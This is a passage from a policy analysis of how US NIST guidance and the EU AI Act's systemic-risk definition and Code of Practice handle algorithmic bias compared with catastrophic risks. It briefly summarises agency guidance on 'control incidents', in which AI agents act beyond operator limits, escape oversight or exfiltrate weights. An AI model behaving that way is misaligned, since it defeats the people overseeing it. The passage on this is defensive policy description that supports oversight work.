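The order covers the parent framework and does not mention the Generative AI Profile. In June 2026 NIST still listed the July 2024 version of the Profile on its website, so the 57 actions tagged with harmful bias remained available to companies. They may change, since NIST would probably have to adjust the Profile if the parent's headings changed. The actions most exposed to the order's wording are the 73 on information integrity, a category that includes misinformation, and to a lesser extent the four on environmental impacts, rather than those on bias.

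In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile of the framework, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

### What the US agencies published in autumn 2026

The autumn documents use new vocabulary because President Trump had federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks, uses the definition in Executive Order 14434, under which SI means the technologies that US law already called AI, plus their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not imply that a system is cleverer than people. A State Department cable extended the wording to emails, speeches and job titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all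 official communications*. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, collected reactions from critics who found the campaign absurd, after the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter's use of "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights.

The former AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) addresses the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that exceed the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight.

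The agencies advise developers to give AI agents only the access they need, restrict the channels through which agents could copy a model's weights, and build ways to cut off an agent's activity quickly. Developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. They should also run drills, bring in independent evaluators, keep evidence, and notify the government after an incident. The agencies also define near-misses, so that companies can learn from escapes that almost happened.

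This is loss of control, or at least an early form of it. MIRI asked NIST to add the subject to the Profile's list in 2024, but NIST declined, and the misuse draft was about malicious users. Two years later, NIST had a whole document on agents that no malicious user directs.

None of the ten practices is about bias, and the definition makes bias hard to include. A hiring agent could rank applicants as instructed and stay within its permissions, yet mark down one group. Because it had not exceeded its task or escaped oversight, there would be no control incident to report, however many people it affected.

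NIST's other autumn documents have a similar emphasis:

- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. They discussed attacks on SI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "Malfunction" could include a discriminatory error, but the future work NIST listed begins with its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents.
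- On 9 November NIST (2026) opened comments on a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, now with a focus on agents. EPIC had cited an earlier edition as evidence that attackers exploit bias.
- On 24 November the agency put out a draft for comment until 22 February 2027, under the title NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies are the tests that the Profile's weapons actions never specified.

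The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which harms the framework covered.

Bank supervision is a useful comparison because lending is one of the oldest areas of concern about algorithmic bias. The OCC wrote its framework to help examiners assess banks' use of SI, including in credit decisions. None of its sixteen components, which range from data governance to cybersecurity, is headed bias or fair lending. The OCC told examiners to look at what SI adds to existing risks, such as compliance and credit, rather than treat it as a separate category. Under that approach, fair lending belongs under compliance, where ordinary discrimination law still applies. The missing heading therefore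 matters less than it would in a voluntary list, where nothing else may cover bias.

### Federal guidance on bias

The US Education Department went further than leaving bias out and narrowed what it treats as discrimination. In July 2026, it decided that a school policy that harms some groups of students more than others would count as discrimination only if the school intended that effect, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). This replaced the disparate impact standard, which had been in place for decades.

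The change matters a great deal for software because algorithmic bias rarely involves intent. For example, if a school buys a program to detect essays written by AI, it might wrongly accuse students who are still learning English three times as often as their classmates. Investigators applying a disparate-impact standard could ask the school to justify that gap in error rates. Under an intent standard, they would need to show that someone meant to treat those students worse. Usually nobody did, and the school simply bought the product without checking it.

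Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reported that the US Education Department withdrew more than 100 guidance documents on 3 December 2026, including one from the Biden years on AI bias. The department called the documents as a group "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and said that removing them would curb federal micromanagement and return power to state and local leaders, according to Modan (2026), in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*. It described one of them, on racism and school climate, as promoting a political preference for diversity initiatives. An expert told Modan that the withdrawal would confuse schools. Schools must still follow civil-rights statutes, but they no longer have the department's explanation of how the law applies to software.

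### How durable is a combined list?

The standalone guidance on AI bias in schools was withdrawn in a single announcement. The Profile, which covers bias alongside eleven other risks, was still in place nearly a year after the White House ordered changes to the framework it is based on. The other risks may have helped protect the material on bias, since a government that wants advice on weapons has a reason to keep the document, but two cases are too few to show this, and NIST's slowness could explain the second. A shared framework also makes its topics easier to target together. The White House could deal with misinformation, diversity and climate in one sentence because NIST had put all three in one place.

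Bias is still on the Profile's list of risks, but that has not led to much new work on it. NIST's publications of autumn 2026 deal mostly with attacks, agents and uplift. Loss of control got its own guidance despite never being on the list, and bias got nothing comparable. The priorities of the people in charge seem to have mattered more than the list. CDT and Data & Society had feared that developers would infer from the scope of a technical draft that bias was a lower priority. By the end of 2025, the British and American governments had announced narrower priorities themselves, so developers no longer had to infer this.

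The strongest protection for the bias entries is the 2020 law that required NIST's framework, which lists fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness the framework must define. The White House can tell NIST to change the framework's wording and can decide which new guidance NIST's staff work on, but it would need new legislation to remove NIST's duty to address bias in the framework.

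## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act also lists bias and weapons together, but only in its explanatory preamble. The binding text defines "systemic risk" in general terms, and one phrase in that definition may exclude algorithmic bias.

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking, where it means the breakdown of a whole financial system rather than the failure of one bank. In the AI Act, its definition determines which risks the developers of the most capable general-purpose models must look for.

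### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51, these rules apply to any model with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and may consider factors such as the number of users.

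A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that pointing to good safeguards is not enough under the Commission's guidelines.

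Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and misuse. The tests are also meant to find systemic risks, so the article requires developers to test for bias, assess it and reduce it only if bias counts as a systemic risk.

### The definition, clause by clause

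The full wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is a single sentence with four conditions.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which is the disputed phrase in the definition. Lawmakers defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

**A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the "Union market".** The EU passed the Act under its power to harmonise rules for the single market, which may explain the commercial wording. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues against limiting the phrase to economic losses, because fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market. The distinction hardly matters for hiring, since an employer who turns away good workers because of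 their ethnicity causes an economic loss too.

The impact must come from the model's reach, or from harm to any of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. The harm may have happened already or be something people could reasonably foresee. The clause does not require mass casualties, and it can cover discrimination that is already happening as well as an attack that may never happen.

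**The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".** The value chain runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers. A biased model passes its bias to every recruiting tool built on it. Bias arguably fits this condition better than weapons do, since one person who gets pathogen advice from one chatbot hasn't spread anything along a supply chain. (The usual answer would be that the dangerous capability itself spreads to every product that contains the model.)

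A widely used model that discriminates can therefore meet the last three conditions without much difficulty, which leaves the first.

### What Recital 110 lists

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page has the most complete list of what lawmakers had in mind. It begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A longer passage follows on risks that "international approaches" have identified. They include:

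- deliberate misuse, and failures of control when a system departs from what people intended
- easier access to CBRN weapons
- offensive hacking
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and loss of privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community

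The EU AI Act includes loss of control among systemic risks, which NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves out. The Act also describes bias broadly, as a risk to "individuals, communities or societies", and lists a model's fairness among the factors that influence systemic risk.

Lawmakers put discriminatory content in the opening list in their own name, so it counts against a narrow definition even if the longer passage only reports risks that other bodies had identified. Researchers also took the recital at face value before the dispute began. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, an expert study published in 2024, sorted the Act's systemic risks into four categories, one of which was harmful bias.

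### The dispute over "specific to"

On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it comes from abilities that the most advanced models have and weaker ones lack. This excludes bias, because small, old models also discriminate. On the broad reading, the capability test mainly determines which models are covered. Once a model is covered, its reach or its effects on the five interests are enough to make a risk systemic.

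The dispute became public in March 2025, when the third draft of the Code of Practice made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights. Eight of the Act's negotiators objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four party groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the national governments.

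In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, the negotiators Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that the code's drafters had confused the criteria for selecting models with the risks that developers must then assess. They compared the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU come under that law's strictest rules and must then assess a list of risks that includes discrimination, whether or not the discrimination is specific to very large platforms. The negotiators also objected on constitutional grounds that a code can't narrow the essential rules of an EU law, because only the legislature can decide them.

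One signatory, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, complained of a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). Civil society groups sent Virkkunen their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which also objected to the downgrading of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The Commission told Fortune (2025) that it would reserve its position until the final draft.

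The negotiators were in a good position to know what they had meant, but their letter quoted the definition's list of protected interests and left out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". If those words only help to select models, they add little to Article 51, which already does that. Courts are usually reluctant to treat words in a statute as redundant. They would also probably give less weight to negotiators' recollections, written months after the law was published, than to its text.

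The narrow reading also fits the Act's text poorly. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also give some help with cyber attacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism. If a risk were excluded because weaker models also pose it, most of the risks listed in Recital 110 would be excluded, including those involving weapons.

They therefore consider a version based on degree, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. Weapons would qualify because a stronger model gives an attacker more help. They also consider a version close to the broad reading, in which a risk counts if it comes from any ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models share it. They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the version based on degree is the better reading of the current law. One reason is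 that the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted.

Another reason is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which Hacker and colleagues read as treating high-impact capabilities as unique to the most advanced models. However, the Commission's announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), named risks to fundamental rights as systemic risks alongside loss of control. The final Code, also from July 2025, left discrimination off its short list of risks that every signatory must assess but kept a way for developers to identify it as a risk.

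The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition of systemic risk means. A ruling is probably years away, because the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026. Lawmakers could have clarified the definition when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they changed other definitions in Article 3 and not this one.

### Is bias worse in the most advanced models?

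If the test is one of degree, the answer depends partly on evidence, and what Hacker and colleagues collected is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models. Implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in openly prejudiced statements, seems to have increased with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. A large comparison found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that greater scale did not guarantee fairness.

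They still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. I find this the weakest step in their argument. Wide use is a matter of reach, and a mediocre model that comes free with popular office software could reach more applicants than the best model. The recital does support their conclusion, since it describes systemic risk as increasing with both capability and reach.

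A test of degree may also exclude serious faults. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 invented or misreported 40% of the material tested, and GPT-4 29%. Because GPT-4 did better, its false output may not count as a systemic risk, although 29% is a very high error rate. And because the test compares models with the most advanced ones, a model could fall outside the rules when a rival releases a better one, even if its own users and faults stay the same.

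### One biased model under each reading

Suppose a model above the compute threshold ranks CVs for thousands of employers. Among equally qualified applicants, it shortlists 50% of those from the majority and 40% of those from one ethnic minority. An older, smaller model has the same gap. Each year the first model ranks 500,000 CVs from the minority group and the older one ranks 5,000. The gap therefore keeps 50,000 minority applicants a year off shortlists with the first model and 500 with the older one.

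| Reading of "specific to" | What decides the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, by type of risk | Weaker models also rank CVs unfairly | Not systemic |
| Narrow, by degree, per applicant | The gap is 10 percentage points in both models | Not systemic |
| Narrow, by degree, in total | The advanced model does 100 times as much harm | Probably systemic |
| Broad | A covered model harms fundamental rights on a large scale | Systemic |

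The two middle rows use the same legal test and the same facts, and differ only in whether harm is counted per applicant or in total. The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, which doesn't settle which count is right. If the developer narrowed the advanced model's gap to 4 points, the model would be fairer per applicant than the older one, which would weaken the case for a systemic risk, but the advanced model would still keep 20,000 people off a shortlist every year.

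### Whether the rules on hiring tools fill the gap

The best policy argument for the narrow reading is that the Act deals with biased hiring elsewhere. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act defines "high-risk" systems mainly by their use, whereas systemic risk applies to general-purpose models. Annex III lists employment as a high-risk use. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, unless it profiles people, which a CV ranker almost certainly does.

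The company that sells the hiring tool, which the Act calls the "provider", must check its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and work to prevent and correct them. The employer, or "deployer", also has duties when using the tool. It makes sense to give the provider much of the work, because it knows which jobs the tool is for and can test it on realistic applications, while the model's developer may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring.

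But these duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date confirmed in the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Tools already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, a grace period discussed in the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

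Even after December 2027, the duties will fall mainly on the vendor and the employer. A vendor can adjust its own tool, but it usually can't retrain the underlying model. If fifty vendors build on the same biased model, each has to find and correct the same fault. The model's developer will have to agree in writing to give vendors the information and technical access they need to comply, which should help.

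A recruiter who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot gets less help. Because this is a high-risk use, the recruiter's firm can legally become the provider. The chatbot's maker must then cooperate with the firm, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception is in the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One sentence in the terms of use might be enough to qualify for it.

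Some biased uses are not on the high-risk list. A chatbot that advises job applicants from one ethnic group to ask for lower salaries may do as much damage as a biased CV ranker, but giving career advice to the public is probably not a high-risk use. The systemic-risk rules are the only part of the Act likely to make anyone test the model for harms like this.

The 2026 amendments removed one obstacle to testing models for bias. To test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The new Article 4a lets model developers use such data to detect and correct bias when no alternative would work, under strict safeguards. The article "does not create any obligation" to do this work, although lawmakers called it a "substantial public interest" in the recitals.

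For now, an applicant rejected because of ethnicity can rely on the EU's older equality laws, which bind the employer whatever software it uses. The model's developer may also have a reporting duty, however "specific to" is interpreted. Article 55 requires developers of covered models to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer that learned its model had caused unlawful discrimination in hiring would arguably have to tell the AI Office, even if the narrow reading had not required it to check for that risk.

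## The EU Code of Practice: from one list to two levels of duty

Developers could not wait for a court to interpret "specific to", because they had to know which risks to assess before their next release. The Code of Practice therefore had to classify discrimination, and the classification changed three times in eight months. The first draft had one list of systemic risks, which included discrimination. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess, and also requires each signatory to search for other systemic risks.

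### The list in four versions

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy and abusive imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Privacy optional, imagery an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | On the main list | "Additional risks for consideration" |
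| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Optional appendix | Optional appendix |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on in a compulsory search | Examples to draw on in the same search |

The first draft, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. The last was large-scale illegal discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies", a phrase from Recital 110. CDT (2024) wanted a broader entry. It called the "large-scale" qualifier unnecessary and asked the drafters to weigh probability and severity openly and on the evidence.

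The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept the qualifier and added two examples: automated decisions that affect large numbers of people, and a model that passes illegal patterns on to many products. It also excluded intentional misuse. The US misuse draft of the same year covered misuse but left out bias. Deliberately retraining a model to reject applicants from one group could therefore have fallen outside both drafts.

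The second draft also shows how the drafters chose the main risks. Some criteria came from the Act's definition, including the disputed phrase about high-impact capabilities. Others were practical, such as whether international bodies already recognised the risk and whether developers had ways to assess it. Discrimination does well on the practical criteria. The rest concerned how fast the harm happens, whether it sets off other harms, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a few people can cause it. An engineered pandemic would meet all four. Discrimination in hiring does badly on them, however many people it affects, because it builds up slowly from thousands of separate decisions.

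Below the main list, the drafters put risks that signatories only had to consider. These included privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and harm from "model malfunction or bias". By December 2024, the Code therefore had two levels of duty, with illegal discrimination on the upper level and other kinds of bias on the lower.

In March 2025 the drafters moved illegal discrimination down as well. *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, names the four risks that remained. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains how signatories were to treat the others. They were to consider a rights risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but select it for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT thought this would actively discourage companies from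 assessing such risks.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which removed discrimination from the main list, also made the duties attached to that list stricter. Developers now had to describe how they would decide not to release a model if its safeguards were insufficient, and get an independent assessment before release. The draft also dropped numerical performance indicators, such as the second draft's target that 100% of identified risks should have a defined unacceptable level. CDT called the new procedure for withholding a model crucial for fundamental rights and complained that it would not apply to risks to those rights.

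Hugging Face disliked the third draft for the opposite reason. It considered cyber offence the only one of the four risks concrete enough to measure, and wanted CBRN, manipulation and loss of control made optional. It argued that without agreed tests, small developers of open models could not prove they had done enough, while large companies could produce results that merely looked relevant. It also described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

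That view of the evidence no longer holds, given the biological safeguards on newer models and the US guidance on agents that exceed their limits. Hugging Face's complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss. If the drafters had chosen risks by how well developers could measure them, there would have been a strong case for including discrimination.

### Three reasons for the change, and the replies

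Sixteen organisations and individuals used the March 2025 letter to Virkkunen, which CDT published, to respond to the arguments for the third draft. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights.

The chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. In reply, the letter described those frameworks as inadequate for the purpose. According to the letter, only one of the nine that the chairs had cited was meant to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

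This reply is persuasive. Companies wrote the frameworks voluntarily, mostly with catastrophic risks in mind, so their omission of bias is not evidence of what the Act requires. The chairs could have kept the familiar procedure, which does save effort, and added discrimination to the risks it covers.

Another argument was that harm to rights arises in applications, such as hiring tools, more than in the underlying model. The third draft described these risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and named the EU's data-protection law and its two main laws on digital platforms. The letter's signatories replied that the Act gives model developers their own duty to assess systemic risks, whatever duties others have. They also argued that some of these risks come from how a developer trains and fine-tunes the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to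 car engines, which regulators check for safety once instead of certifying every vehicle built around them.

CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk tool has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving information. A fault in the underlying model may escape.
- The AI Act also requires some users of high-risk tools to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but this applies to public authorities and a limited group of private firms.
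- The Digital Services Act requires assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines, and not every model developer runs one.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights at all.
- Data-protection law applies to some models and not others, and regulators decide which case by case.

CDT also noticed that developers had to document their measures for detecting bias in training data but didn't have to share that information with the companies building on their models, even though those companies would have inherited responsibility for bias.

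The second draft already contained a better answer to the argument about applications. It allowed for the possibility that a model developer could sometimes assess a risk but not reduce it. That describes hiring quite well. The developer can't know which cut-off score an employer will use, but it can run thousands of test job applications through the model and tell its customers how large the gap is between groups. Some of the work belongs downstream, which is a reason to divide it but doesn't explain why the developer's part should be optional.

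The remaining argument was about the Act's wording, and the letter relied mainly on the eight negotiators who favoured the broad reading of "specific to". CDT added evidence from research on prejudice against African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The research found that larger models could understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against it. If that pattern is general, some discrimination grows with capability and could count as systemic even on a fairly narrow reading. But a finding about one American dialect is limited evidence for a claim about discrimination across Europe.

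The chairs' strongest argument was from the law's wording, because a code that helps companies comply with a law can't add duties the law doesn't contain. They held to it after the drafting ended. In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they said the core of the definition was that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for such risks. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

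### Two routes into the final chapter

The final text is a compromise. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the work on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, required signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways.

The Code's fixed list requires every signatory to treat CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, whatever it thinks of its own model. These entries refer to discrimination only once, noting that manipulation could involve "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion.

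The other is an open search, in which the developer compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, under the five interests in the Act's definition, which include fundamental rights. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images. It must also consider past incidents, research on similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

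The developer then examines each candidate's possible sources, which the drafters list and which include "discriminatory bias". It also checks whether the risk meets three conditions from the Act's definition, including the disputed requirement that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters also list features that contribute to a systemic risk. Most of these favour sudden disasters, but one added since the second draft, that the risk increases with the model's reach, supports treating discrimination as a systemic risk.

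This is more than the third draft required, because a signatory can no longer leave non-discrimination out of its search. It can still consider the risk and then exclude it by adopting the narrow reading of "specific to". The drafters copied those words from the Act without adding a definition, so the Code doesn't settle how to read them.

### A biological attack and a biased hiring model

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that can answer questions about virology and rank job applications. Its staff must take the biological risk through every step, but their duties on hiring discrimination depend almost entirely on the first step.

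**Identification.** The biological risk is on the fixed list, so staff start by writing scenarios for it, such as a novice who uses the model to obtain and grow a pathogen. They write scenarios for hiring discrimination, perhaps one in which fifty recruiting tools inherit the same bias, only if they keep it after searching for risks beyond the list. Otherwise, the remaining steps don't apply to it.

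The analysis duties are the same for every identified risk. The company must gather information, test the model, work out how harm could come about, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. The tests must be at least state of the art, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most of them. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

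The main test for the pathogen might be an uplift study with novices. For hiring, staff might test matched applications and interview people from the groups likely to lose out, since the Code's examples of how to gather information include community consultations and mention "vulnerable groups". These methods would be quite unusual in a framework that covered only catastrophic risks, and the Code includes them because its search for risks also covers rights.

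**Acceptance.** Even if the developer has identified both risks, different rules apply to deciding whether each is acceptable. For the biological risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a tier might begin where the model's help doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure. For discrimination, the developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

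Tiers have to refer to capabilities, which often won't suit discrimination because a model can discriminate a little or a lot at almost any level of ability. The second draft would have let developers define tiers by expected harm or scale of use, which fits discrimination much better. The exception in the final Code is therefore sensible, but the drafters did not require the substitute criteria to be measurable, so a developer could try to rely on a vague standard such as "no unreasonable disparity".

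A developer can measure bias precisely enough to leave the safety margin the Code requires, so measurement is not the obstacle. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference in shortlisting rates between two equally qualified groups. It tests 2,000 applications from each group, and the model shortlists 50% of one and 46.5% of the other. The measured gap is 3.5 points, but with samples of that size the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true gap could be more than 6. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, and this result wouldn't leave one. With about 19,000 applications per group, the margin of error falls to 1 point. If the measured gap stayed the same, the true gap would probably lie between 2.5 and 4.5 points, which is within the limit. Running 38,000 applications through a model is routine work, and far easier than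 recruiting novices for a laboratory study.

**Mitigation.** If either risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary until safeguards have reduced the risk. The Code could therefore keep a discriminatory model off the market, but only if the developer has identified discrimination as a systemic risk and set a limit that the model exceeds. By contrast, NIST tagged none of its release thresholds or halting plans with harmful bias.

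The safeguards would differ. To prevent biological misuse, the developer might filter virology papers out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or limit some functions to vetted users. These measures must withstand attempts to get around them, and the developer must protect the model from thieves who could remove them. To reduce hiring bias, it could retrain the model or, in another of the drafters' examples, give other companies tools to reduce the risk themselves. It could also forbid using the model for hiring, which would be cheap, but a recruiter with a chatbot subscription could easily ignore the ban.

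**Reporting.** The developer must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. For each identified risk, the report contains all relevant test results, how staff scored them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the developer dropped discrimination during its search for risks, the report must still describe how it conducted the search but doesn't have to include any bias tests.

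If a developer leaves out a risk, an outside evaluator is unlikely to correct the omission. CDT complained that evaluators under the third draft would assess only the risks the developer had identified, and the final text has the same limitation. The AI Office is better placed to correct it because it can read the developer's description of how it searched for risks and ask why one is missing.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

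The deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, whether or not it had identified the risk beforehand. The developer must also report an incident if it suspects that its model was reasonably likely to have been involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
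| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| A breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer has to give the chain of events, the people harmed, the causes and what it intends to do.

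It's reasonable to give reports of rights violations the longest deadline, 15 days. When a power grid fails, officials may be able to limit the damage if they learn the cause within two days. A biased hiring tool has probably been in use for months, so another week or two matters less. The greater difficulty is that the 15 days may start long after the harm does, because bias is harder to notice than a blackout. If the tool begins to reject applicants unfairly in March and a newspaper reveals this in November, the developer's 15 days may start in November.

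The Code partly allows for this by requiring developers to look for incidents as well as wait for complaints. They must review media reports, research papers and incident databases, tell customers how to report problems, and use what they learn in their next search for systemic risks. A developer that had reported several cases of unlawful discrimination would find it hard to explain to the AI Office why discrimination was still not on its list. For present harms, this link between incidents and the search for risks may be the most useful connection in the chapter, because the evidence can come from people who had no part in the original assessment.

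### Who signed, and what outsiders can see

By 30 July 2025, the French developer Mistral had committed to signing the Code, along with Google, OpenAI and others, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the chapter that contains both the fixed list and the open search. The Code's fixed list doesn't bind Meta, but the company still has to identify and reduce systemic risks as the Act defines them.

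It's much harder to find out what the signatories have done about discrimination than who they are. The AI Office receives their frameworks and Model Reports largely unredacted. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information from them.

If a published framework never mentions discrimination, the company may therefore have examined the risk and decided that it wasn't systemic, or it may have barely looked. A bias test in a published report wouldn't show that the company had treated bias as a systemic risk either, because companies run such tests for other reasons. To establish that a signatory had considered discrimination and decided it wasn't a systemic risk, someone would need to see its account of how it searched for such risks.

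Evidence from before the final Code gives little reason to expect that many companies added it. According to the letter, eight of the nine frameworks that the chairs had cited did not deal meaningfully with human rights. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a free template written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the third draft and lists only that draft's four main risks as known unacceptable risks. A company that copied it would start with no entry for discrimination. METR didn't present the template as its ideal framework. The third draft also did not yet require the open search, so a company that followed the final text would have to add to the template.

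### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office worked with signatories for a year before it could compel anyone to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it. During that year, the Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It planned to continue these talks after 2 August 2026, possibly more intensively, and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

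The Office can start by demanding documents, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also obtain access to a model for its own tests, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

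The Office could most simply find out how a company had handled discrimination by demanding the list of risks the company started with and its reasons for removing any of them. Whether it does will depend on how it interprets "specific to". The Commission named risks to fundamental rights as systemic risks in 2025, which suggests that the demand would be legitimate, but the chairs' request to limit enforcement to frontier risks suggests the opposite.

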